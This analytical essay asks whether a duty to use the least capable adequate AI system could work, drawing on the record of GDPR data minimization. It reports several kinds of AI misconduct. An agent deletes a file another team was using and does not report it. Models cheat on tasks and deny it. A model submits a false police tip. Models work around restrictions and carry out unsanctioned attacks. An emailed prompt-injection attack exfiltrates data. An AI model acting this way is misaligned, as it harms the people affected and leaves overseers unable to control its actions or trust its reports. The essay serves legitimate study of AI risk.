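# Capability minimization: could a duty to use the least capable adequate AI system work, judged by the record of data minimization?

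## The privacy rule and the proposed AI rule

Privacy law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need. Capability minimization is a proposed parallel rule for artificial intelligence, under which organizations would use the least capable AI system that performs the task adequately. The rule could come from a statute or from an organization's own policy. It is unclear whether it could work in either form, because no jurisdiction appears to have enacted it in full.

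Suppose a city office wants software to sort incoming letters by department. A small program trained on a few thousand old letters can do this. So can a large language model, which could also draft legal arguments, write software and translate the letters. Under capability minimization, the office would have to use the small program if it sorts well enough.

Under both rules, an organization names a task, works out the minimum the task requires, and goes without the rest. The data rule has decades of statutes, regulators, court rulings and fines behind it, so it is the nearest thing the AI rule has to a track record. But a field in a database and a model's ability to write software are different sorts of thing, so a lesson from data protection carries over to AI only by inference unless evidence about AI systems supports it separately.

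### What the GDPR requires

The best-known version of the data rule is in Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Under Article 5(1)(b), an organization may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and nobody may later process them "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Lawyers call this purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(c) contains data minimization, under which the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", judged by the organization's purpose. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and processing includes storing, consulting and disclosing data as well as collecting them, so the duty continues after collection.

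The two rules work in sequence. An organization must first fix its purpose, at the latest when it collects the data, and only then can it judge which data are necessary. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, explain this with a pizza delivery service. The service needs a customer's address to deliver the pizza, but it does not need to know the customer's religion or politics. Ideally, it would delete the address after delivery. But it may also keep the address for a few months so that returning customers don't have to give it again, and it could probably use the address to mail them a new menu.

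The address stays the same throughout that example, but each further purpose makes a longer storage period or another use necessary. Whoever writes the purpose therefore decides much of what counts as necessary. This is why the law requires a specific purpose. Hoofnagle and colleagues read the GDPR as treating "product development" and "optimizing services" as too vague. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on how specific a purpose must be.

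"Necessary" also implies a comparison. Recital 39, in the GDPR's preamble, says that organizations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. "Reasonably" leaves room for cost and convenience, so the legal minimum can be more than the smallest amount of data that could conceivably suffice. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's national regulators, pairs necessity with proportionality in its plain summary, *What are the basic processing principles under the GDPR?*, and judges both "in light of the purpose envisaged". "Adequate" sets a floor, so an organization that holds too little data to do the job properly has not complied either. Capability minimization has a similar floor, but its "adequately" describes how well the system performs, while the GDPR's "adequate" describes the data.

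Article 5(2) makes the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed, responsible for the principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance". In practice, the controller needs to have its reasons ready before anyone comes to inspect. A controller that hires another company to run a customer survey remains the controller, and the survey company is only its processor. A customer's consent does not release the controller from the duty to minimize either. Hoofnagle and colleagues contrast this with the American approach, which leaves people to read privacy notices and choose for themselves.

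The inspectors are the supervisory authorities, independent public bodies that each member state sets up, such as France's CNIL. Anyone who believes that an organization has mishandled their data can complain to an authority and can also sue for compensation. An authority may restrict the processing or impose a fine. The maximum fine for breaching the Article 5 principles is €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million. In setting a fine, the authority has to weigh how grave the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted on purpose.

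The rule is much older than the GDPR. The United States Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) published an early set of privacy principles in a 1973 report, and Congress applied them to the federal government in the Privacy Act of 1974. The OECD Guidelines followed in 1980, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 in 1981, and the European Union's Directive 95/46 in 1995. Compliance with the directive was poor. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced it and has applied since May 2018.

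The rule also exists outside Europe. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, compared six data protection laws and found that they share two requirements: a purpose must limit how data is used, and the data must be relevant to that purpose. The wording varies. Brazil's law uses the phrase "minimum necessary", which sounds stricter than the European text. California's lets a business collect additional categories of data if it gives consumers notice.

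### General-purpose models, agents and deployers

Applying a rule like this to AI would have been simpler when most AI systems did one thing. A program that reads postcodes has hardly any surplus capability to minimize. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and its developer did not build it for any single one. For example, the same large language model behind a chat assistant can summarize contracts in one office and write code in another.

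The GDPR's data minimization rule depends on the purpose being set before the data are collected, but a general-purpose model's capabilities exist before any particular user has a purpose for them. The closest parallel in privacy law is an organization that gathers all the data it can in case they prove useful, which data minimization forbids. The parallel is imperfect, because an office that rents a language model to sort letters did not accumulate the surplus capabilities and may have no way of declining them. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less* that developers typically offer a model through a single access point, with the same internal weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) for every user and every request. A customer can often choose a smaller model, but it gets all the capabilities of whichever model it chooses.

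AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools and accounts, complicate matters further. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) single out one difference from earlier generative AI, which is that agents can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. They report that the deployment of agents increased sharply in 2025, with rising autonomy, and that this continued into 2026. What an agent can do depends on both its model and its permissions. If the city office gives an agent access to the mailbox, the agent can answer residents as well as sort their letters. With read-only access to a folder of scans, it cannot answer them, however capable its model is. A deployer can therefore reduce what the whole system can do without changing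 the model.

The deployer is the organization that puts an AI system to use, here the city office. The provider is the company that built the model. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper on where policy can intervene, treats model developers, application deployers and end users as separate stages. Capability minimization places its duty on the deployer, which knows the task. A provider cannot tell whether a customer's letters need a large model or a small one.

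Yet a data controller decides on both the purpose and the means and can inspect its own database, whereas a deployer decides on the purpose but knows the model only through the provider's documentation and whatever tests it can run itself. Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open source projects, and conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. If a legislature copied Article 5(2) into an AI statute and bound only the deployer, it would demand proof from a party that holds only part of the evidence. This is an inference from the structure of the two rules, since nobody has tried it.

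### Neighboring rules in AI safety and security

Several existing rules resemble capability minimization, and some share its name. The oldest is least privilege, a computer security principle that gives a program or user only the access its task needs. Bengio and colleagues put it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has extended it to "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this rule as giving an agent only the autonomy it requires for safe, bounded tasks. Neither rule restricts the choice of model, so an organization could satisfy both with the most capable system on the market.

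The same holds for *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), despite its title. It proposes a mechanism that recalculates, at each step of an agent's work, which tools the agent may see. The argument for it is that removing a tool differs in kind from telling a model not to use it. Instructions make misuse less likely, and an attacker may find a way around them, but nobody can misuse a tool that is absent. This is true of the removed tool, but removing it protects less when one of the remaining tools can do the same damage.

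Yudkowsky wrote *Minimality principle*, a wiki entry last edited in October 2017, for the builders of the first artificial general intelligence. He argues that every increment of power adds danger in that setting, so the builders should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the machine. His principle minimizes danger directly, whereas capability minimization is a rule for ordinary deployers that limits capability in the hope that danger will fall with it.

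Researchers have come closest to the proposed duty in mathematical form. Rauba and colleagues treat the capability of a language model as a dial with settings g, which determines how much of the model's internal computation a given request can reach. Their objective is to choose a setting for each request x so as to

minimize the average of g(x), subject to: average task score ≥ u₀

where u₀ is a level of performance that somebody fixes in advance. Data minimization can take almost the same form. Ganesh and colleagues consider a table of personal data used to train a predictive model, decide entry by entry what to keep, and

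minimize the number of entries kept, subject to: loss(reduced data) − loss(full data) ≤ α

where loss measures the model's errors on the original data and α is the largest deterioration they will tolerate.

The data version compares performance with what the full dataset would achieve, while the AI version sets an absolute target. This difference matters for any legal text. If a statute on AI followed the data version and required a deployer to use the weakest system that performs almost as well as the best one available, the standard would rise each time a provider released a better model. The city office might then have to replace a satisfactory sorting program, which it could keep under an absolute target. The word "adequately" in the definition of capability minimization suggests an absolute target, which somebody has to set.

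### What a "no more than necessary" rule has to settle

Anyone drafting either rule has to decide what purpose the data or AI system must be necessary for. If the city office states its purpose as "sorting letters by department", the small program is enough. "Handling correspondence" would justify a model that drafts replies, and "improving service to residents" would justify nearly any system.

The drafter also has to say which alternatives count and how much extra cost a deployer must accept. The alternative to a large model might be a smaller one, the same model with fewer permissions, conventional software or a clerk. European law has a general method for such comparisons, the proportionality test, whose steps are suitability, necessity and balancing. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's scientific service, has applied the test to AI, but to the question of how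 much safety testing regulators may demand from providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, not how capable a deployer's system may be.

The minimum is harder to measure for AI than for data. An inspector can check whether an organization needs each field on a form, but a model's capabilities can't be itemized this way. One model may be weaker than another at mathematics but stronger at persuasion, so a deployer needs some way to rank the two models before it can show that it chose the "least capable" one.

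Finally, someone has to check compliance. Under the GDPR, the controller must justify the data it processes, and a supervisory authority can test that justification and impose a fine. A company that adopts capability minimization as internal policy could assign the checking to its security department or its auditors, but they answer to the same management that chose the system. A legislature would have to find an outside body, give it access to the deployer's test results and the provider's knowledge of the model, and decide what happens when the two conflict.

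## What "the least capable adequate system" can mean

Under capability minimization, a deployer looks at the available systems, sets aside those that perform the task too poorly, and uses the least capable of the rest. As a formula, the deployer must choose a system s from a set S so as to

minimize C(s), subject to: Q(s, T) ≥ q₀

Here S is the set of available systems and T is the task. Q(s, T) is system s's score on a test of the task, and q₀ is the adequacy threshold, the lowest score that counts as good enough. C(s) is the system's capability, expressed as one number.

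Someone has to specify each of these before the formula can give an answer. If S contains only AI products, the deployer never has to consider whether a clerk or an ordinary mail filter would do. If no system in S reaches q₀, the formula has no solution, and the deployer must either go without or lower the threshold. C(s) is the hardest to specify because "capability" can mean several things.

### A city office with 100,000 emails

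Suppose the city office receives 100,000 emails a year. It has to send each email to the right one of 12 departments and draft a reply, and it is considering three systems. A small classifier, trained on old emails, would pick the department and attach one of 60 standard replies. A mid-sized language model would pick the department and write a reply for a clerk to check and send. A frontier agent, built on one of the most capable models on sale, would also look up the resident's file and send the reply itself. The office tests all three on old emails. The results below are invented for illustration.

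| System | Emails sent to the right department | Drafts usable with minor corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with templates | 96% | 65% |
| Mid-sized language model | 97% | 85% |
| Frontier agent | 98% | 94% |

If the office requires 95% for sorting and 80% for drafts, the classifier fails on drafts and the duty requires the mid-sized model. If the drafting threshold were 60%, the office would have to use the classifier, and if it were 90%, the office could use the agent. Whoever sets the threshold q₀ can therefore decide which system the office may use without mentioning capability.

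An average can also hide the failures that matter most. The classifier would misdirect 4,000 of the 100,000 emails a year. If 1,000 of the 100,000 report something urgent, such as a gas leak, it could misdirect all of them and still pass. Rauba and colleagues use an average of this kind as the constraint in their version of the problem. An office that cares about urgent mail would need a separate threshold for it.

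Performance above the threshold doesn't count under the formula either. The agent's drafts are usable nine percentage points more often than the mid-sized model's, which would spare the clerks 9,000 rewrites a year, but the duty would still exclude the agent. A rule that weighed benefits against risks might allow it. This strict form of capability minimization makes sense only if surplus capability is risky enough to justify giving up such gains, which depends on whether less capable systems are safer.

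### General ability and breadth

C(s) could stand for at least five quantities: the model's general ability, the range of tasks it can do, the data and tools it can access, its autonomy, and the amount of computation a request can reach inside it.

General ability is how well a model does across many difficult tasks. Minimizing it means choosing a weaker model. The closest official text is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its General Conference adopted in November 2021. Under paragraph 25, no process in the life cycle of an AI system "shall exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims or objectives". Under paragraph 26, whoever makes "the choice to use AI systems and which AI method to use" should be able to show that the method is appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, respects human rights and the document's other values,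 suits the context, and has a rigorous scientific basis.

These paragraphs limit the choice of system and also apply to the decision whether to use AI at all. But "proportional" is looser than "least". Several methods may be proportional to the job of sorting mail, and paragraph 26 would let the office choose any of them. The word "method" is also a problem, because the examples of methods in paragraph 2 are techniques such as machine learning, planning and search. A mid-sized language model and a frontier model both use machine learning, so the office could argue that paragraph 26 does not cover the choice between them. Paragraph 25 might cover that choice, if running a larger model than the task needs counts as a "process" that exceeds what is necessary. UNESCO does not settle this, and it recommends that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis".

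Breadth is the number of different kinds of task a system can do, and it can vary independently of how well the system does them. A chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else, while a weak chat model can attempt thousands of tasks and do most of them badly. A provider can make a model narrower by removing an ability from it.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) adds that Moonshot also removed such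 material from the environments where the model practices by trial and error, and aimed to preserve general programming skill.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves four tasks in five, probably because exploiting software takes many of the same skills as writing it. K3.1 Pro remained strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If two abilities depend on mostly the same skills, a provider can't remove one completely without damaging the other.

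Whether K3.1 Pro counts as "less capable" depends on the comparison. It scores lower on the hacking test than the version without the cuts and lower than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. A deployer that upgraded from K3 would have more than doubled its system's hacking score, even though K3.1 Pro's maker had deliberately reduced that ability.

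Only a provider can reduce capability this way, because it happens during training. The reduction is fairly durable. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release. Their research priorities include testing what such models can do after someone deliberately retrains them for harm.

### Access and autonomy

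A deployer has much more control over what a model can access. Bengio and colleagues define least privilege for agents as limiting an agent's capabilities to "the minimum necessary for its current task and context". Administrators of older computer systems typically set permissions once, but an agent's limits should change with its task, and it should get wider access only when somebody explicitly authorizes it.

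The practical guidance is all about permissions, tools and isolation, although "capabilities" in that definition could be read to cover the model itself. Deployers should fit permissions to their own setting, require fresh authorization for anything outside the agreed scope, and keep agents from running with excessive access to the host machine. One example is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has no network access by default and can edit files only in the active workspace. Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as a baseline requirement for agent security, though not yet an enforceable regulation.

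Access matters a great deal for an office that reads email from strangers all day. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack in which someone emails an organization hidden instructions. When an employee later asks an AI assistant to summarize the thread, the assistant follows the instructions instead, collects earlier emails and attachments, and sends them to the attacker. If the assistant had no permission to send mail, this attack would fail at the last step.

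Another example in Sotiropoulos is harder to stop by limiting access. An agent has a tool that accepts commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary", and an attacker's message leads it to treat valid records as old and delete them. If the task includes deleting old records, the agent needs permission to delete. Requiring a person to approve each deletion would help, and this reduces the agent's autonomy while leaving its access unchanged.

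Least agency concerns autonomy. It comes from OWASP's work on the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks developed with more than 100 experts and published in December 2025. TechRepublic describes the rule as a limit on how much autonomy an agent gets, while ThreatLocker, a security vendor, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behavior "adds no value".

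The difference between these wordings would matter in a statute. TechRepublic's assumes an agent will be used and limits what it does alone. ThreatLocker's could lead the city office not to use an agent at all, since sorting an email takes a single step. But neither would keep the office from using a frontier model to write drafts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists ten risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools and leaked credentials, but not the use of a more capable model than the task needs.

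### Computation inside the model

In Rauba and colleagues' "least-privilege language model", the dial g limits the internal computation a request can reach. The system has three parts. A monitor collects signals about each request, such as the text of the prompt or the user's role. An allocator is a rule that uses those signals to choose a value of g. An enforcer holds the model to that value while it computes the answer. At the city office, the allocator might set g low for a question about opening hours and high for a legal complaint.

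The enforcer works on the model's weights, which are arranged in large tables called matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two other matrices, B and A, and at setting g it uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

where bᵢ is column i of B and aᵢ is row i of A. Each term adds at most one independent direction in which the output can vary. The number of independent directions is the rank of the matrix, so W(g) has a rank of at most g. Its outer dimensions stay the same, which lets the rest of the model run as before. A higher setting makes everything available that a lower one does, and more. The stored weights do not change, so the operator can choose a different setting for the next request.

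Cutting down an ordinary model in this way ruins it, because it was trained only at full rank. Rauba and colleagues therefore trained the new matrices further. At each step they optimized the model at the full setting and at one lower setting picked at random, so that it learned to work at both.

They tested the method on three small models, with half a billion to about one billion parameters, using artificial tasks whose difficulty they could control. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contains a given sequence. The results for that task on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, compare five rules for choosing the setting and are averaged over runs with accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

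| Rule for choosing the setting | Accuracy | Average rank used |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 100% | 896 |
| Always the lowest | 78% | 56 |
| One fixed setting, chosen on trial data | 93% | 299 |
| Start low, go up step by step while the model is uncertain | 90% | 178 |
| Start low, jump to the highest if the model is uncertain | 90% | 353 |

Going up step by step used about 40% less rank than the fixed setting, but accuracy was three points lower and difficult inputs needed repeated runs. A fixed setting has to be high enough for the hard cases, so it is higher than the easy ones need. The city office has the same problem if it picks one system for all 100,000 emails. But the savings vary a lot between models. Llama-3.2-1B reached between 96% and 98% accuracy on all three tasks at its lowest setting, a rank of 128 out of 2,048, so adjusting the rank for each input would have saved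 little.

The method can also reduce a model's ability in particular subjects. Rauba and colleagues searched for combinations of layers to restrict in Qwen2.5-0.5B and found some that lowered its exam scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while largely preserving its scores in other subjects. This resembles what Moonshot did with hacking, except that an operator can undo the restriction and needs no new training data.

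Their case for restricting the computation, instead of filtering the answers, starts from repeated attempts. If a model produces a harmful answer with probability p each time, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, the chance over 1,000 attempts is 63%. An output filter may catch many of these answers, but the model can still produce them.

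Rauba and colleagues tested whether a low setting removes an ability or only hides it. They gave Pythia-1B, another of the models, a bracket-matching task and told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At high ranks, the accuracy of its answers fell to near chance, as intended, but a simple statistical probe could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe's accuracy also fell to near chance, which is good evidence that the model no longer computed the answer at those ranks, at least for this task.

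It is much weaker evidence about large commercial models. Rauba and colleagues caution that rank is only a proxy for capability and that a given rank need not correspond to a particular skill. They also warn that clever prompting or further training may recover capabilities that a low setting suppresses. The method also requires control over the weights, so an office that rents a model over the internet could use it only if the provider offered the settings.

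### Five answers for one office

What the city office would have to do depends on which quantity it minimizes. The table assumes that the office keeps its thresholds of 95% for sorting and 80% for drafts, and that the frontier model still meets them without the agent's extra permissions.

| Quantity minimized | What the office would do | Can it use the frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Use the mid-sized model | No |
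| Breadth of tasks | Buy a model specialized in municipal mail, if one exists | Only if the provider removes its unrelated abilities |
| Access | Let the system read incoming mail and save drafts, but not open other files or send anything | Yes |
| Autonomy | Have a clerk check and send every reply | Yes |
| Reachable computation | Run one model at a low setting for routine mail and a higher one for difficult mail | Yes, if the provider offers the settings |

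The rankings can even reverse. Suppose the office sets up the classifier to send its standard replies automatically. The classifier is by far the least capable of the three systems, but it now has more autonomy than a frontier model whose drafts a clerk must review. Sending a resident the wrong standard reply about an eviction does more harm than producing a badly worded draft that a clerk catches.

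Reducing one quantity may also increase another. The mid-sized model might reach 80% only if it can search the office's past correspondence with residents, while the frontier model reaches it from the incoming email alone. The office would then have to choose between capability minimization in the sense of general ability, which favors the mid-sized model, and data minimization, which favors the frontier model.

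A legislature could deal with such conflicts by ranking the five quantities, or by prohibiting only the clear cases, in which another adequate system is lower on at least one quantity and no higher on any other. Under the second approach, using the frontier agent with full access to residents' files would be unlawful if the same agent could do the job without the files. The office could still choose between the two models in the last example. This approach demands less of deployers, but an authority could apply it without deciding how to weigh access against ability.

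### A legal duty and a company rule

Companies can already adopt rules of this kind. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide to AI agents for corporate security chiefs, advises them to "grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task". The guide mostly uses "capability" to mean access, since it measures possible damage by whether an agent could reach one file or the whole organization. Anthropic's own default is to enable a system for a small group, watch what happens, and then expand access.

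A company can leave "narrowest" undefined, because its security chief decides what the word means and can change the decision next week. It can also name a product instead of using the formula, for example by assigning the mid-sized model to the mail team. If a manager wants the frontier agent, the company can make an exception, and no resident has a right to object.

Because a legal duty would have to work between parties who disagree, the statute, or a regulator acting under it, would need to specify which quantity counts as capability, who sets q₀, and the date on which S is determined. The date matters because providers keep releasing small models that do what only large ones could do before. The mid-sized model might be the least capable adequate system when the office buys it but not a year later. Without a fixed date or a review period, the office could break the law by continuing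 to use the same model.

The burden of proof would also differ. The office could stop after testing three products under an internal rule, but a statute modeled on the GDPR would require it to demonstrate compliance, and a supervisory authority could ask why it never tested a fourth. This is an inference from data protection law, since none of the AI texts discussed here places such a burden on a deployer.

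## Does less capability mean less risk?

The argument for capability minimization has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ability beyond what the task needs adds possible harm.
2. It adds no benefit to the task.
3. The deployer should therefore do without it.

A city office that uses a model to sort and answer mail does not need the model to be able to break into computer networks, and an attacker who took control of the model might use that ability against the city. If both claims are true, the extra ability adds risk without helping the office.

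The same argument supports data minimization. A pizza delivery service that never asks about its customers' religion cannot leak the answers. For data, the first premise is close to a logical truth, because deleting records leaves a smaller part of the same collection. Let D be everything an organization holds and D′ what remains after it deletes the surplus. An intruder who copies D′ gets nothing that a copy of D would not have contained, so

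harm from a leak of D′ ≤ harm from a leak of D

An organization can rely on this without estimating how likely a leak is. Deletion can do other kinds of harm. For example, a clinic without dates of birth could confuse two patients who share a name. But the clinic needs the dates for its purpose, so data minimization lets it keep them.

A weaker AI model is usually a separate system with its own training and its own mistakes, rather than a subset of a stronger one, so switching to it may remove an ability to hack and add a tendency to misread letters. The inequality therefore doesn't apply to a change of model, though it does apply to a reduction in access, since an agent that loses permission to send mail has fewer actions open to it and no new ones. Whether weaker models are safer has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed.

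### What stronger models can do

The clearest evidence for the first premise comes from cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, measures whether a model can take over simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports the times and costs.

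| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All three models come from OpenAI, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the oldest. The two newer ones formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation also had no security team and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't mean that a customer could break into a real company with the public version.

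It still separates the older model from the newer ones. An attacker who hijacked an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have failed to take over a network like this, but would probably have succeeded if the agent had used either Astra model without working safeguards. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, found a smaller gap on a wider range of problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

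However, a criminal who wants a frontier model's hacking skills can try to rent the model directly, whatever the city office buys. By contrast, if a clinic deletes the only copy of a medical record, nobody can steal it. The office's choice of model affects only the harm that someone can do through the office's passwords, files and network. Surplus capability is therefore most dangerous in a system with a lot of access, and it adds much less danger in one that can only save drafts.

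### How often models misbehave

A model's ability to do damage matters only if it makes a mistake, misbehaves or falls under someone else's control, and these failures aren't always more common in stronger models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, on December 1, 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly.

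For this benchmark, Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks across 11 environments. It repeated each variant five times and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

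| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over Zero Energy in every run, cheated the least. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, cheated almost 80 times as often. If both were good enough for the city's mail, a duty to minimize general ability would favor Flash.

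The ranking doesn't show that capability prevents cheating, because these products also differ in their developer, age and training. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, from the same developer, allow a closer comparison. Sol cheated slightly more often, and single attempts to extract help with weapons succeeded slightly more often against it (2.3% against Astra's 1.4% for chemical weapons, and 3.3% against 2.9% for biological weapons). These gaps are small, and the cheating rates are uncertain (the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%). An office that moved from Astra to Sol would therefore lose little safety on these measures, while one that moved to another developer's model could lose a lot.

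In other tests, strong models often misbehaved. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five frontier models in the AI Security Institute's tests had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Evidence about GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol is mixed as well. OpenAI tested both with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authorized scope. But in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than Sol when the only instruction was to complete a cyber evaluation. The institute had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks.

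A rough calculation shows how refusals and skill work against each other. Suppose that a jailbreak does harm only if the model agrees to help and then solves the problem. Combining OpenAI's refusal rates with Irregular's success rates gives

GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% × 15% ≈ 6%

GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% × 38% ≈ 3%

The stronger model would be the safer of the two on an average challenge in Irregular's set. But on a target as hard as Zero Energy, the older model's chance of success would be close to zero and Astra's would be about 8.5%. The companies tested different requests, so these figures are only illustrative. An attacker who can keep trying may also get past the refusals eventually, leaving only the difference in skill.

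### A false police tip from a small model

Some harms require very little capability. During an automated test on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled in the form, writing that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

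The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to ABC News, the company had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms.

Any model that can fill in a text box could have done this, so replacing a frontier model with a small one would not have removed the risk. The model did need access to the live internet and a way to submit the form. A stronger model might have understood that it shouldn't practice on a murder inquiry, but a single incident isn't enough to establish that.

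Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which takes more skill than filling in a form. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found in this investigation had minimal real-world impact. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the company attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Greater capability could make this habit more harmful by giving a model more ways around the restriction.

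### Hidden instructions in the mail

Emails with hidden instructions are another risk for the city office. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) calls such attacks indirect prompt injection, a term that also covers instructions in documents and web pages.

The strongest recent models resist these attacks well but not completely. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the office received 100 hostile emails a year and the rate for indirect attacks applied to them, the model would follow about three. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one in which any attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded.

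Other models do far worse. Faisal reports that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time in Gray Swan's tests, which allowed 15 attempts. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to attack, although they cheated more often than OpenAI's models. A deployer who wants the safest model therefore has to know which failure matters most for its task. These comparisons are between models from different developers, so they can't isolate the effect of model size.

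This risk probably doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability. The office's small classifier can only choose one of 12 departments and one of 60 standard replies. A hostile email might trick it into a wrong choice, but it cannot obey an instruction to collect old emails and send them to a stranger. A weak language model can follow such an instruction and may be poor at recognizing it as an attack. A stronger one may recognize more attacks, but when it misses one, it would carry out more ambitious instructions. Replacing a frontier model with the classifier would remove this risk, but replacing it with a mid-sized language model might increase it.

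This creates a problem for the second premise too. The office needs a system that can recognize an attack, but if it tests only sorting and drafting, it would treat that ability as surplus and could discard a safeguard.

### How often and how badly

Frequency and severity can point in opposite directions, so a deployer has to combine them. For a system s, expected harm is

H(s) = Σ nᵢ(s) × dᵢ(s)

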